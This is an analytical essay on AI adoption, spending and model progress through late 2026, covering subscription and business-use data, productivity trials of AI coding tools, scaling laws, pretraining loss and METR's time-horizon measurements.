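ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites a Bloomberg report. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that over half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 but did so about seven months late, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). No product of the 1980s AI boom had an audience close to this size.

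In February 2026 OpenAI had reported 900 million weekly users, more than 50 million individual subscribers and more than 9 million paying business users. If the December figure covers both kinds of customer, paying users rose by about 70% in ten months, while total users rose by a third. Roughly eleven in twelve users still pay nothing. Some may subscribe later, but until then OpenAI bears the cost of serving them.

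Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, found from US credit and debit card data that about 2.9% of consumers were paying for at least one major AI service in April 2026. Nearly all of them had basic plans costing $30 a month or less. The data came from the payments company Fiserv, which pays one of the researchers as an adviser. Nordqvist (2026), in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*, explains that the main analysis covered 82 million people and kept only the months in which a person made at least 20 card payments, so that the card was probably that person's main one. The records leave out free users and anyone whose employer pays.

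Two banks have found that few of their customers pay for AI. About 3% of households were paying in February 2026, according to Bank of America figures reported by Michigan Public (2026). PNC Bank's figure was about 2%, according to CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*. But Bank of America found 10% more paying households than a year earlier, while PNC found roughly 155% more. These figures imply that about 2.7% of Bank of America's households and 0.8% of PNC's were paying a year earlier. The banks may have counted different services, and their customers differ. It is safe to conclude that few American households pay for AI, but how fast the number is growing is unclear.

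### Leaving a provider or leaving AI

Egan and colleagues found that the major providers keep between 20% and 45% of their paying customers for a year, which would mean losing 6% to 13% a month if customers left at a steady rate. Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, contrasts the yearly retention rates with a median of 91% for companies that sell software to businesses. The comparison exaggerates the difference, as Lisa partly acknowledges, because the 91% is a share of revenue, not of customers, and business buyers behave differently from consumers.

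A service can have a low retention rate because subscribers switched to a competitor or because they stopped paying for AI altogether. Suppose 100 people subscribe to ChatGPT and only 40 still do a year later. If 50 of the other 60 have moved to Claude or Gemini, 90 of the original 100 still pay for AI. If all 60 have stopped paying for any AI service, only 40 do. ChatGPT's retention rate is 40% in both cases, but only the second would suggest that people are losing interest in AI.

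Egan and colleagues' other findings suggest that switching accounts for a good part of the losses. More customers change provider around the release of a major model. In the researchers' statistical model of consumers' choices, people cared much more about having some AI service than about which one. Fewer customers also now pay for several services at once. When someone who paid for both ChatGPT and Claude keeps only ChatGPT, Anthropic loses a subscriber but the number of people paying for AI stays the same.

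PNC found that AI subscriptions were "getting stickier", which suggests growing loyalty. Both findings can be true if retention has improved from a very low level, or if customers leave one provider but keep paying another.

Customers who switch easily between providers are a problem for AI companies even if they all keep using AI. Egan and colleagues expect providers to have little power over prices unless their models become much more distinct. That supports Gary Marcus's comparison with airlines, but not a prediction that people will stop using AI.

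### How many companies use AI

Consumer subscriptions are a poor measure of adoption by businesses, whose spending matters more to a company like Anthropic. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% of American businesses used AI, and 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The Bureau surveys a nationally representative sample of businesses every two weeks, which makes this the best measure of how many businesses use AI.

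In November 2025, the Bureau changed its question from whether a business used AI in producing goods or services to whether it used AI in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that uses a chatbot only to write its adverts should now answer yes. Comparing rates from before and after the change would therefore exaggerate the growth. But adoption was already rising fast before the change. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI grew by 68% in the year to September 2025.

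The survey also gives a two-person workshop the same weight as a national bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that the 18% of firms using AI at the turn of the year accounted for 32% of employment, so the average firm using AI was about twice the size of the average non-user.

Workers report more AI use than their employers do. Allen cites a survey in which about 41% of individuals said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. Firms that report using AI employ only 32% of workers, so even if all of them used it, another 9% of workers would have to be using it at firms that report no use. The worker and employer surveys cover somewhat different groups, so 9% is a rough figure, but some employees are clearly using AI without their employer counting it.

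Businesses have become better at predicting their own adoption. The trade site TechInformed describes a US government study that compared firms' expectations with what happened six months later. In late 2023 firms expected the share using AI to rise by more than a quarter, but it rose by 14%. In late 2025 more than 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and by the second quarter of 2026 just over 21% were. In a bubble where companies announced plans and then quietly dropped them, adoption would have fallen further behind expectations.

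Firms' spending on AI has grown far faster than the number of firms using it. The number of firms rose by about a sixth in the first half of 2026, while the combined annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI more than tripled between January and August. Some of that revenue came from consumers and from other countries, but the difference is so large that most of the growth probably came from existing customers using AI more heavily. The industry's income depends more on how much a smaller number of customers use AI than on the total number of users, which advocates usually cite as evidence.

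Surveys of this kind also don't show how many firms stop using AI. If 3% of firms start using AI and 2% stop, the share using it rises by one percentage point, just as it would if 1% started and none stopped. The Bureau would have to publish results for the same firms over time to show how many stop.

### The claim that 95% of organisations saw no return

Critics who call business adoption fragile often cite *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report from NANDA, a research project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to its summary, companies had invested $30 billion to $40 billion in generative AI, and 95% of organisations were "getting zero return".

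The researchers reviewed more than 300 AI projects that companies had made public, interviewed people at 52 organisations, and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. None of these is a random sample of businesses. Companies choose which projects to publicise, and leaders who attend industry conferences may be unusually keen on AI or unusually frustrated with it. The samples are also small. If the 5% who succeeded came from the 52 organisations, that would be only two or three of them, and three in 52 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 16%.

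The definition of success matters more than the sample. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) quotes a more careful sentence from the MIT report, according to which 5% of "integrated AI pilots" were bringing in millions and the vast majority had no measurable effect on profit and loss. A pilot is a limited trial of a tool. If a company runs 20 pilots and one earns millions, 95% of its pilots have failed, but the company has done well.

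A pilot can also have real benefits, and be worth paying for, without measurably changing a company's profit. Suppose the tool being tested saves 50 employees an hour a day over 220 working days a year, and their time costs $60 an hour. It saves $660,000 a year. In a company with $1 billion of annual costs, that is less than 0.1%, far too little to notice among changes in sales, wages and exchange rates. If the employees spend the extra hour on other work, the company's costs do not fall at all.

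The 95% covers only formal investments. Fortune (2025) reported from the same study that employees at more than 90% of the companies were using personal chatbot accounts for everyday tasks, often without permission, while only 40% of the companies had bought official subscriptions. People who use a tool without permission presumably find it helpful, which suggests that adoption is more durable than the formal investments indicate. But this use adds little to AI companies' revenue, because a free or $20 account brings in much less than a large business contract.

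*We're not in an 'AI winter'* (Goldman, 2025) quotes two consultants who interpreted the stalled pilots differently. Steve Hall of ISG called them the testing that companies ought to do before committing serious money. Rowan Curran of the research firm Forrester blamed executives for vague orders, such as telling every employee to use generative AI twice a day, and said that his clients were not pulling back. Both men work for firms that advise companies on technology, so they have an interest in clients continuing, but what happened next supports them. Anthropic's existing customers raised their spending about ninefold over the following year, whereas companies that had tried AI and found it useless would have cut theirs.

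The report still identified a real obstacle, attributing most failures to systems that did not learn from feedback or adapt to a company's way of working. It was published in July 2025, before coding agents became good enough for regular use, so its findings describe an early stage of business adoption and cannot show that companies today are failing at the same rate.

### Programmers who felt faster than they were

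Surveys depend on what people believe about AI, and those beliefs can be wrong. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR, a research group that tests AI systems, ran with 16 experienced programmers in the first half of 2025. The programmers worked on large open-source projects (those with public code) that they had contributed to for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, each about two hours long, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

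The programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, while economists and machine learning experts had forecast savings of nearly 40%. Afterwards, the programmers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

Becker and colleagues offered several explanations. The programmers already knew their projects well, so AI had little to add, and the projects were hard for AI tools to handle because they averaged more than a million lines of code. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. The researchers warned against applying the result to other settings, such as small new projects or unfamiliar code.

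The programmers' mistaken belief that AI had made them faster matters more to the dispute about a winter than the slowdown itself. Many of them kept using Cursor, the AI code editor that METR had given them, and some said that working with AI took less effort. That may be a good enough reason for a person to pay for a tool, but employers usually pay for more output. If employers had bought AI tools because their staff felt faster, they might have cancelled once they measured the results, much as the early customers of expert systems did. This could have happened even after a year of rising sales.

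METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools in August 2025, but the attempt partly failed. METR (2026) reports that the ten returning programmers finished tasks 18% faster with AI, while 47 new recruits finished 4% faster. Neither result clearly differs from zero, since the margins of error run from 38% faster to 9% slower for the returning programmers and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the new recruits.

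The trial was difficult to run because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, even though METR would have paid them $50 an hour for work they had chosen themselves. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks that AI helped most, and METR thinks its estimates of how much AI helps are probably too low.

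A trial like this measures how AI affects work, not whether people will keep paying for it. But the refusals are also evidence about payment, because people turned down money rather than work without AI for a few hours. That evidence is weaker because METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour, which probably put some people off. Programmers in the first trial misjudged how much AI was helping, so their reluctance to give it up shows that they would dislike working without it, but not how much output they would lose.

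### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally checks before it is added. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

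The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To separate the effect of AI from other changes, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI with their coworkers' output in the same months. On this more cautious estimate, AI raised output by 46%. Developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, so the true effect could be larger or smaller. Two other statistical methods put the average effect of starting to use AI at 14% and 18%, neither clearly above zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate a benefit that grows with use.

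In their study, He and colleagues found little sign that developers manipulated the numbers to meet the public target, for instance by splitting one change into several. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61 rather than shrinking. Each developer's output rose after they started using AI, not when the target was announced, as it might have if people were responding to pressure. The benefit was much smaller in older code, which fits METR's finding about large, mature projects.

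Developers' output was about 1.5 times its earlier level after three months of using AI and twice its earlier level after nine. If practice caused this increase, developers have more to lose by giving up AI the longer they have used it. However, productive developers also have more reason to use AI, which may explain part of the link.

The company's monthly spending on Claude Code, its main AI coding tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. The April rate comes to about $10,300 per developer per year. If the company spends $200,000 a year on each developer, AI would pay for itself by making their work about 5% more valuable, leaving aside the extra time colleagues spend checking that work. The company could therefore justify the bill even if most of the extra pull requests were worthless.

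These developers were about as likely as any to benefit from AI, because their company already favoured it and set no limit on how much they could spend. A more cautious company might have gained less or stopped paying sooner.

### More code than finished software

An employer gets little from extra code unless it leads to software that somebody uses. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. They matched each person who started using an AI tool with someone similarly active in the same week one year earlier, when the tools were less common. They measured how much output rose at each stage of software development for people who used all three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer and agents that work alone.

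| Stage | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 |

Programmers wrote 17 times as much code but released only 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of software development needs both the previous stage's output and human effort, such as checking code or deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other.

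A simplified version shows how strongly this limits the benefit. Let c be the amount of code and h the amount of human effort, both starting at 1, and suppose that they matter equally. With an elasticity of 0.25, the output of the next stage is

output = (½c⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Writing 17 times as much code raises it by 26%, and no amount of code could raise it by more than that. Doubling both code and human effort doubles output. The equal weights are invented, and in Demirer and colleagues' full model the newer tools also do some of the work at later stages. Even so, writing code faster helps less and less while people still have to check and approve everything.

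Companies can ease this limit by letting AI do the checking, as the company studied by He and colleagues did. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the share of its pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. People also approved more changes without comment. The share of changes that the company later had to undo did not rise, which is reassuring, but that measure would miss faults that take longer to appear.

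Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people used the extra software. New apps became more common in most of the four large app marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. More of the new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. Either the additional apps were poor or people had not yet discovered them, and the data cannot show which.

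If AI helps a company make more apps but not sell more of them, the company has to recover the cost of the tools in another way. It might make the same software with fewer people, or write programs for its own staff that it could not have afforded before. Demirer and colleagues' data do not cover software that companies write for internal use or sell to other businesses, which may account for much of the benefit. Their results give reason to doubt that a 180% rise in coding activity will make customers willing to pay 180% more, but do not show that customers are overpaying now.

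### What people would accept to give up AI

Economists sometimes measure the value of a free or cheap service by how much money people would accept to go without it. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2026) did this for generative AI with online choice experiments and found that the benefit to American consumers, beyond what they pay, is substantially larger than the industry's estimated US revenue. Frequent users valued AI most, followed by people who used it at work and paying subscribers.

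Suppose someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot would want at least $50 a month to give it up. That person is unlikely to cancel in a recession and might accept a higher price. But the extra $30 of value does not help the chatbot's maker if a similar product costs $20 or is free. People also tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. A large benefit to consumers suggests that use would survive a winter, but it does not show what would fund new data centres.

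Technical workers say they value AI at far more than $50 a month. METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers, academics and company founders between February and April 2026, and the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. For someone who earns $10,000 a month, that would be $2,900, more than three times the monthly AI bill per developer at the company that He and colleagues studied.

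METR regards this as weak evidence. The question was hypothetical, an AI model estimated the respondents' salaries, and some answers exceeded the respondent's entire pay. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts were probably more likely to reply. The respondents also said AI made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable. But METR's own staff, who knew that programmers in the first trial had misjudged the effect, gave lower estimates than any other group. METR has suggested a better test, in which some respondents would actually lose their AI tools for a month.

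### Which kinds of use would survive a winter

Broad use protects AI against a loss of public interest, but not much against a funding winter, because most users pay nothing and a company can still count as an AI user while spending almost nothing. For example, if the software company that doubled its pull requests went back to its July 2025 level of use, its spending on Claude Code would fall by 95%, but the Census Bureau would still count it as a business that uses AI.

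Deep use brings in much more money, but customers can reduce it gradually. A company that wants to save money can keep using AI but set a monthly limit for each employee, use a cheaper model for routine work, or stop running agents overnight. If companies did this, revenue from usage charges would fall much faster than the number of customers. This is the most plausible form of the critics' claim that adoption is fragile, and such a fall would be hard to predict from user numbers or adoption surveys.

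Revenue from AI is safest where customers would find it hard to stop using it, and the evidence for such use is strongest in programming. The company that He and colleagues studied now produces about three times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. AI programs write about 90% of its pull requests and check most of them, so if the company stopped using AI, its staff would have to take on work they have not done for months. Companies that have reorganised their work in this way will cut other expenses first. There is much less evidence of this kind for other occupations, and Demirer and colleagues warn that software is by far the most advanced use of generative AI.

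However, investment depends mostly on how fast use is growing, and limited adoption helps the advocates' case because it leaves plenty of room for growth. About four-fifths of American businesses do not use AI yet.

Growth from heavier use by existing users has a limit. Spending on Claude Code at the software company rose about twentyfold in nine months. Another twentyfold rise would bring it to more than $17,000 a month for each developer, about as much as a well-paid programmer earns. Few employers would pay that unless AI were doing the work of at least one more person. Once spending per programmer approaches that limit, further growth will require other occupations to use AI as heavily, or AI that can replace much more of a programmer's work.

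## What measurements of model progress show about scaling

Spending on AI tools cannot keep rising at its recent pace unless the tools take over more kinds of work, so investors are betting on models that do not exist yet. For years, developers improved their models mainly by scaling, which means using more computing power, more data and larger networks. Critics have expected scaling to stop working since at least 2018, when Piekniewski argued that it would in image recognition. Measurements from late 2026 show that models are improving faster than before. But much of the improvement comes from better methods, and it is less clear that better methods require hundreds of billions of dollars.

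### How a scaling law works

A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it predicts the next piece of a text over and over again. Researchers measure its average error, or loss, on text that it did not see in training. A scaling law is a formula for how the loss falls as developers use more computing power. A common form is

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. E is the loss that no model could avoid, because text is not perfectly predictable. The rest of the loss is the reducible error, and α determines how quickly it shrinks as C grows. OpenAI's researchers put α at about 0.05 in 2020, though it varies with the data and the type of model.

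With that value, ten times the computing power cuts the reducible error by about 11%, because 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Another tenfold increase cuts the remaining reducible error by about 11%.

| Increase in computing power | Share of reducible error removed |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 11% |
| 100 times | 21% |
| 1,000 times | 29% |
| 1,000,000 times | 50% |

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, points out that halving the error takes about a million times as much computing power. He argues that this is a poor return even if the trend continues forever, whereas Gary Marcus objects that the trend might end.

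Cheaper chips help only slowly. If their performance per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, a developer with a fixed budget has to wait about seven years for ten times the computing power. Anyone who wants the next 11% sooner has to spend more or find a better method.

### Why a small fall in error can bring a large gain

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how developers calculate the loss, also called log-perplexity. For example, they give the model the words "I really like" and look up the probability it assigned to the actual next word, "chocolate". They take the negative natural logarithm of that probability, do the same for every token (a word or part of a word) in the test text, and average the results.

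In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), reported the losses of the company's models for the first time. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a 37% chance, GPT-4 40%, and the later model 47%. With a gain of seven percentage points, OpenAI went from a chatbot that often failed at school mathematics to a system that could do original research.

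One reason is that most tokens are easy or impossible to predict, and only a few, such as the result of a step in a proof, require real understanding. Suppose one token in 50 is of this kind, and the probability a model gives the right answer on those tokens rises from 5% to 50%. This tenfold improvement on the tokens that matter lowers the model's average loss by only ln(10) ÷ 50, or 0.046, less than a third of the drop between GPT-4 and the later model.

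By the same arithmetic, the loss can fall without anyone noticing, if the model only gets a little better at predicting punctuation or common phrases. In 2024 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton, argued that scaling laws predict only the loss, whereas users care about what a model can do, and that nobody can work out from the loss which abilities will come next. OpenAI's figures support the second point. As the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked about the published chart, nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. So an investor who is certain that ten times the computing power will reduce the error by 11% still does not know what product the money will buy.

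### The flat years in pretraining

OpenAI tested 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own computer code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. A further drop of 0.07 would take a little over five months at the new pace, compared with more than three years at the old one. Pachocki expects another set of major new abilities after a drop of about that size, when the loss is between 0.68 and 0.70.

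The slow period counts against the claim that scaling had never faltered. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Critics who said in 2024 that pretraining had hit a wall were describing a real slowdown, at least at OpenAI.

They were wrong to infer that the models would stop improving. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single capabilities index, on which GPT-3.5 scores 119, GPT-4 126 and GPT-5.2 152. The 7-point gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 came with a drop in loss of 0.08, while the 26-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 came with almost no drop in loss. The scores are uncertain by several points, but not by enough to change which gain was larger.

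The chart has weaknesses as a test of scaling laws. It plots loss against date, though Raschka would have preferred computing power. Without that, readers cannot tell whether OpenAI's returns diminished before 2026 or whether it chose not to train much larger models. The test text is also small and consists only of code, so a developer could reduce this loss by adding more code to the training data without improving the model in other ways.

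Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. One possible cause is that GPT-4o divides text into longer tokens than GPT-4 did. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI did not correct for the change, the later models would look worse than they were, which would account for part of the plateau.

### Gains from training after pretraining

Most of the progress during the flat years came from reinforcement learning. After pretraining, the model attempts many problems, a program or another model checks its answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Models trained this way, called reasoning models, learned to reason at length before answering. The first appeared in late 2024.

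In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to OpenAI's figures with data from his own company. Loss does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning, so models with similar loss can differ in capability. In his examples, as reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3.

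Epoch AI found that the top score on its index rose almost twice as fast in the two years to the end of 2025 as in the two years before. The speed-up began at about the time reasoning models arrived. But reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and most tests in such an index are of that kind. Epoch AI therefore warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

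Developers can also improve results by letting a model use more computing power while it answers. At first this helped only up to the amount per task that the model had used in training. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes newer models that keep improving well beyond that amount. A customer with a valuable problem may now pay for a hundred times the usual computing power on a single question, which would give builders of data centres a source of demand that does not depend on anyone training a larger model.

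### Running out of text, power and chips

Voss (2026) writes in *AI Scaling Laws Slow as OpenAI Inference Hits $2.3B* that developers could run out of public human-written text to train on as early as 2028. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that this would happen between 2026 and 2032. Developers can train new models on text generated by older ones, but Voss warns that errors then build up from one generation to the next.

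Running out of new text would matter less if models could learn more from the text developers already have. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a typical public training method and a typical public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and compared the results on ten fairly easy tests. Better text was worth as much as 12 times the computing power, and better methods were worth 3.7 times. The text improved because people became better at collecting and filtering it from the web.

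Filtering must have a limit too. These models also used about one ten-millionth of the computing power of leading ones, so the proportions could differ at full size. Reinforcement learning is another way around the shortage, because a model can generate its own attempts at a problem and a checker can discard the wrong ones. In 2018 Piekniewski could reasonably say that only games supplied unlimited practice of this kind. Programming and mathematics now do too, but negotiation and medical diagnosis mostly do not.

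Power and chips are further from limiting individual training runs. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the supply of both would allow runs of about 2×10^29 operations by 2030. Kaplan writes that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Compute per run could therefore grow by a factor of 2,000, which would remove about a third of the reducible error at the exponent of 0.05.

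Developers lack enough computing power to serve all their customers and run all their experiments at once, which is why Anthropic paid extra for capacity at short notice in the third quarter. This shortage is unlikely to cause a funding winter. It can stop investment from growing as fast as companies would like, but each new data centre has customers waiting for it while the shortage lasts, so investors face a greater risk when it ends.

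### Longer tasks and uneven reliability

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on each task, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

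*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that models' time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold a year. The best public model of March 2025 had a horizon of about an hour. On METR's new and harder tasks, the best models now reach 27 hours, more than three working days.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated these figures under different assumptions about the human times, some of which rest on very few attempts. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons were much less certain. Counting the people who failed a task raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. The trend is therefore better evidence than any single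 horizon. Whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people remains untested, and if it did, the doubling time could be wrong too.

Simple scaling could not have produced this trend. Suppose a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of work. To work ten times as long with the same chance of success, it must make mistakes one-tenth as often. If mistakes fell in proportion to the reducible error, ten times the computing power would lengthen the horizon by only 12%. So either mistakes fall much faster than the reducible error, or models have learned to detect and correct them.

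Marcus and William Eden expected unreliability to limit what AI could earn, and a 50% success rate sounds useless for most jobs. METR also reports horizons at 80%. For GPT-5, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Six months later, METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours and 63 minutes. The 80% horizon grew to about 2.5 times its earlier length and the 50% horizon to more than six times, though the comparison is rough because METR revised its tasks in between.

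If models made mistakes at a constant rate, the 50% horizon would be about three times as long as the 80% horizon. The 50% horizon was more than five times as long for GPT-5 and almost 14 times as long for Opus 4.6. These models can evidently finish some tasks that take people days and still fail others that take an hour. This causes trouble for customers because often nobody can tell which kind a task is until the work is done.

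Whether this matters commercially depends on the cost of checking. Suppose a job would take a person 27 hours at $100 an hour, or $2,700. A model that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average. If each attempt costs $100 to run and takes the person two hours to check, the job costs $600. If each takes 15 hours to check, the job costs $3,200, which is more than hiring the person to do it. These prices are invented, but they illustrate why programmers can get so much from an unreliable system, since they can check its work by running tests. Marcus's premise that customers will pay little for a system that makes errors is true only where the errors are expensive to find.

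Naam (2026) doubts that the horizons apply to real work in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He estimated METR-style horizons at 80% success from models' scores on the capabilities index and compared them with what OpenAI and Google reported about their staff's use of AI. The estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. OpenAI reported that in October its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, whereas METR's horizon at a similar success rate was 27 hours.

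Real tasks come with unclear instructions, and much of what a person needs to know for them isn't written down, so we should expect some gap. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, it would amount to a delay of about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's pace. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would imply. Four months of data from one company is too little to establish that. Over the slightly longer period from March to October, the share of those research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed doubled from 23%.

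Models also progressed rapidly on a different kind of test, ARC-AGI-3, which consists of small games whose rules and aims the player has to discover. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best models scored under 1%. By November, on the standard setup, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. Astra scored 100% with software adapted to OpenAI's models, so about 30 points depended on the tools around the model. The designers chose tasks that models could not solve by recalling their training data, which makes the results hard to reconcile with Marcus's old argument that neural networks fail outside that data. However, developers knew about the test and may have trained their models on similar games.

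### Whether the faster pace will last

METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own help with the research probably accounts for most of the acceleration, and it saw no strong diminishing returns. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

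In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a less dramatic explanation. Each company's pace of progress may have doubled once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning, and Anthropic began later than OpenAI. Nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also doubled their pace once, in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's models did not speed up then.

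If AI's help with research caused the change, better models should bring more help and still faster progress. If a new training method caused it, the gain happens once, and progress may slow again when the method is fully in use. OpenAI's progress could help distinguish the two explanations, because the company had already adopted the method and now also has capable agents. A second doubling in its models' abilities would favour METR's explanation. Its models' loss has fallen faster this year, but Radar Digital reports that measures of their ability have not accelerated to match.

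Under either explanation, research could still eventually run short of computing power for experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling of pace without such a shortage rules out the strongest versions of this worry, but that a shortage could still appear later.

Developers could also choose to slow progress. Pachocki published OpenAI's losses because he wants developers to agree on limits they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan replied that a limit on loss alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, and he proposed limits based on what finished models can do. If the companies adopted either plan, a plateau in the measurements would not be evidence that scaling had failed.

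### Whether better algorithms justify the spending

Kaplan writes that better algorithms have driven the growth in models' abilities in recent years more than additional computing power has. His colleague Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, attributed the company's latest gains mainly to better training methods, which he said had produced stronger models with the same computing power or less, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

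The figure of 10^26 operations is surprisingly small. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2×10^25, so most of the 2026 Claude models used no more than five times as much. At an exponent of 0.05, a fivefold increase would remove less than 8% of the reducible error. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning. However, it doesn't cover all of the year's models, and a reply to backslashN suggests that the largest, such as Claude Fable, may have used more.

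A rough calculation shows how little of Anthropic's money such a training run needs.

1. Suppose a chip can do 10^15 operations a second and spends 40% of its time doing useful work. It completes 4×10^14 useful operations a second.
2. A run of 10^26 operations then takes 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.
3. At $3 per chip-hour, the run costs about $210 million.

Anthropic spent roughly $6.5 billion on computing for research in the first half of 2026. One run of this size would cost about 3% of that. The rest presumably paid for experiments, abandoned runs, larger models and preparing data.

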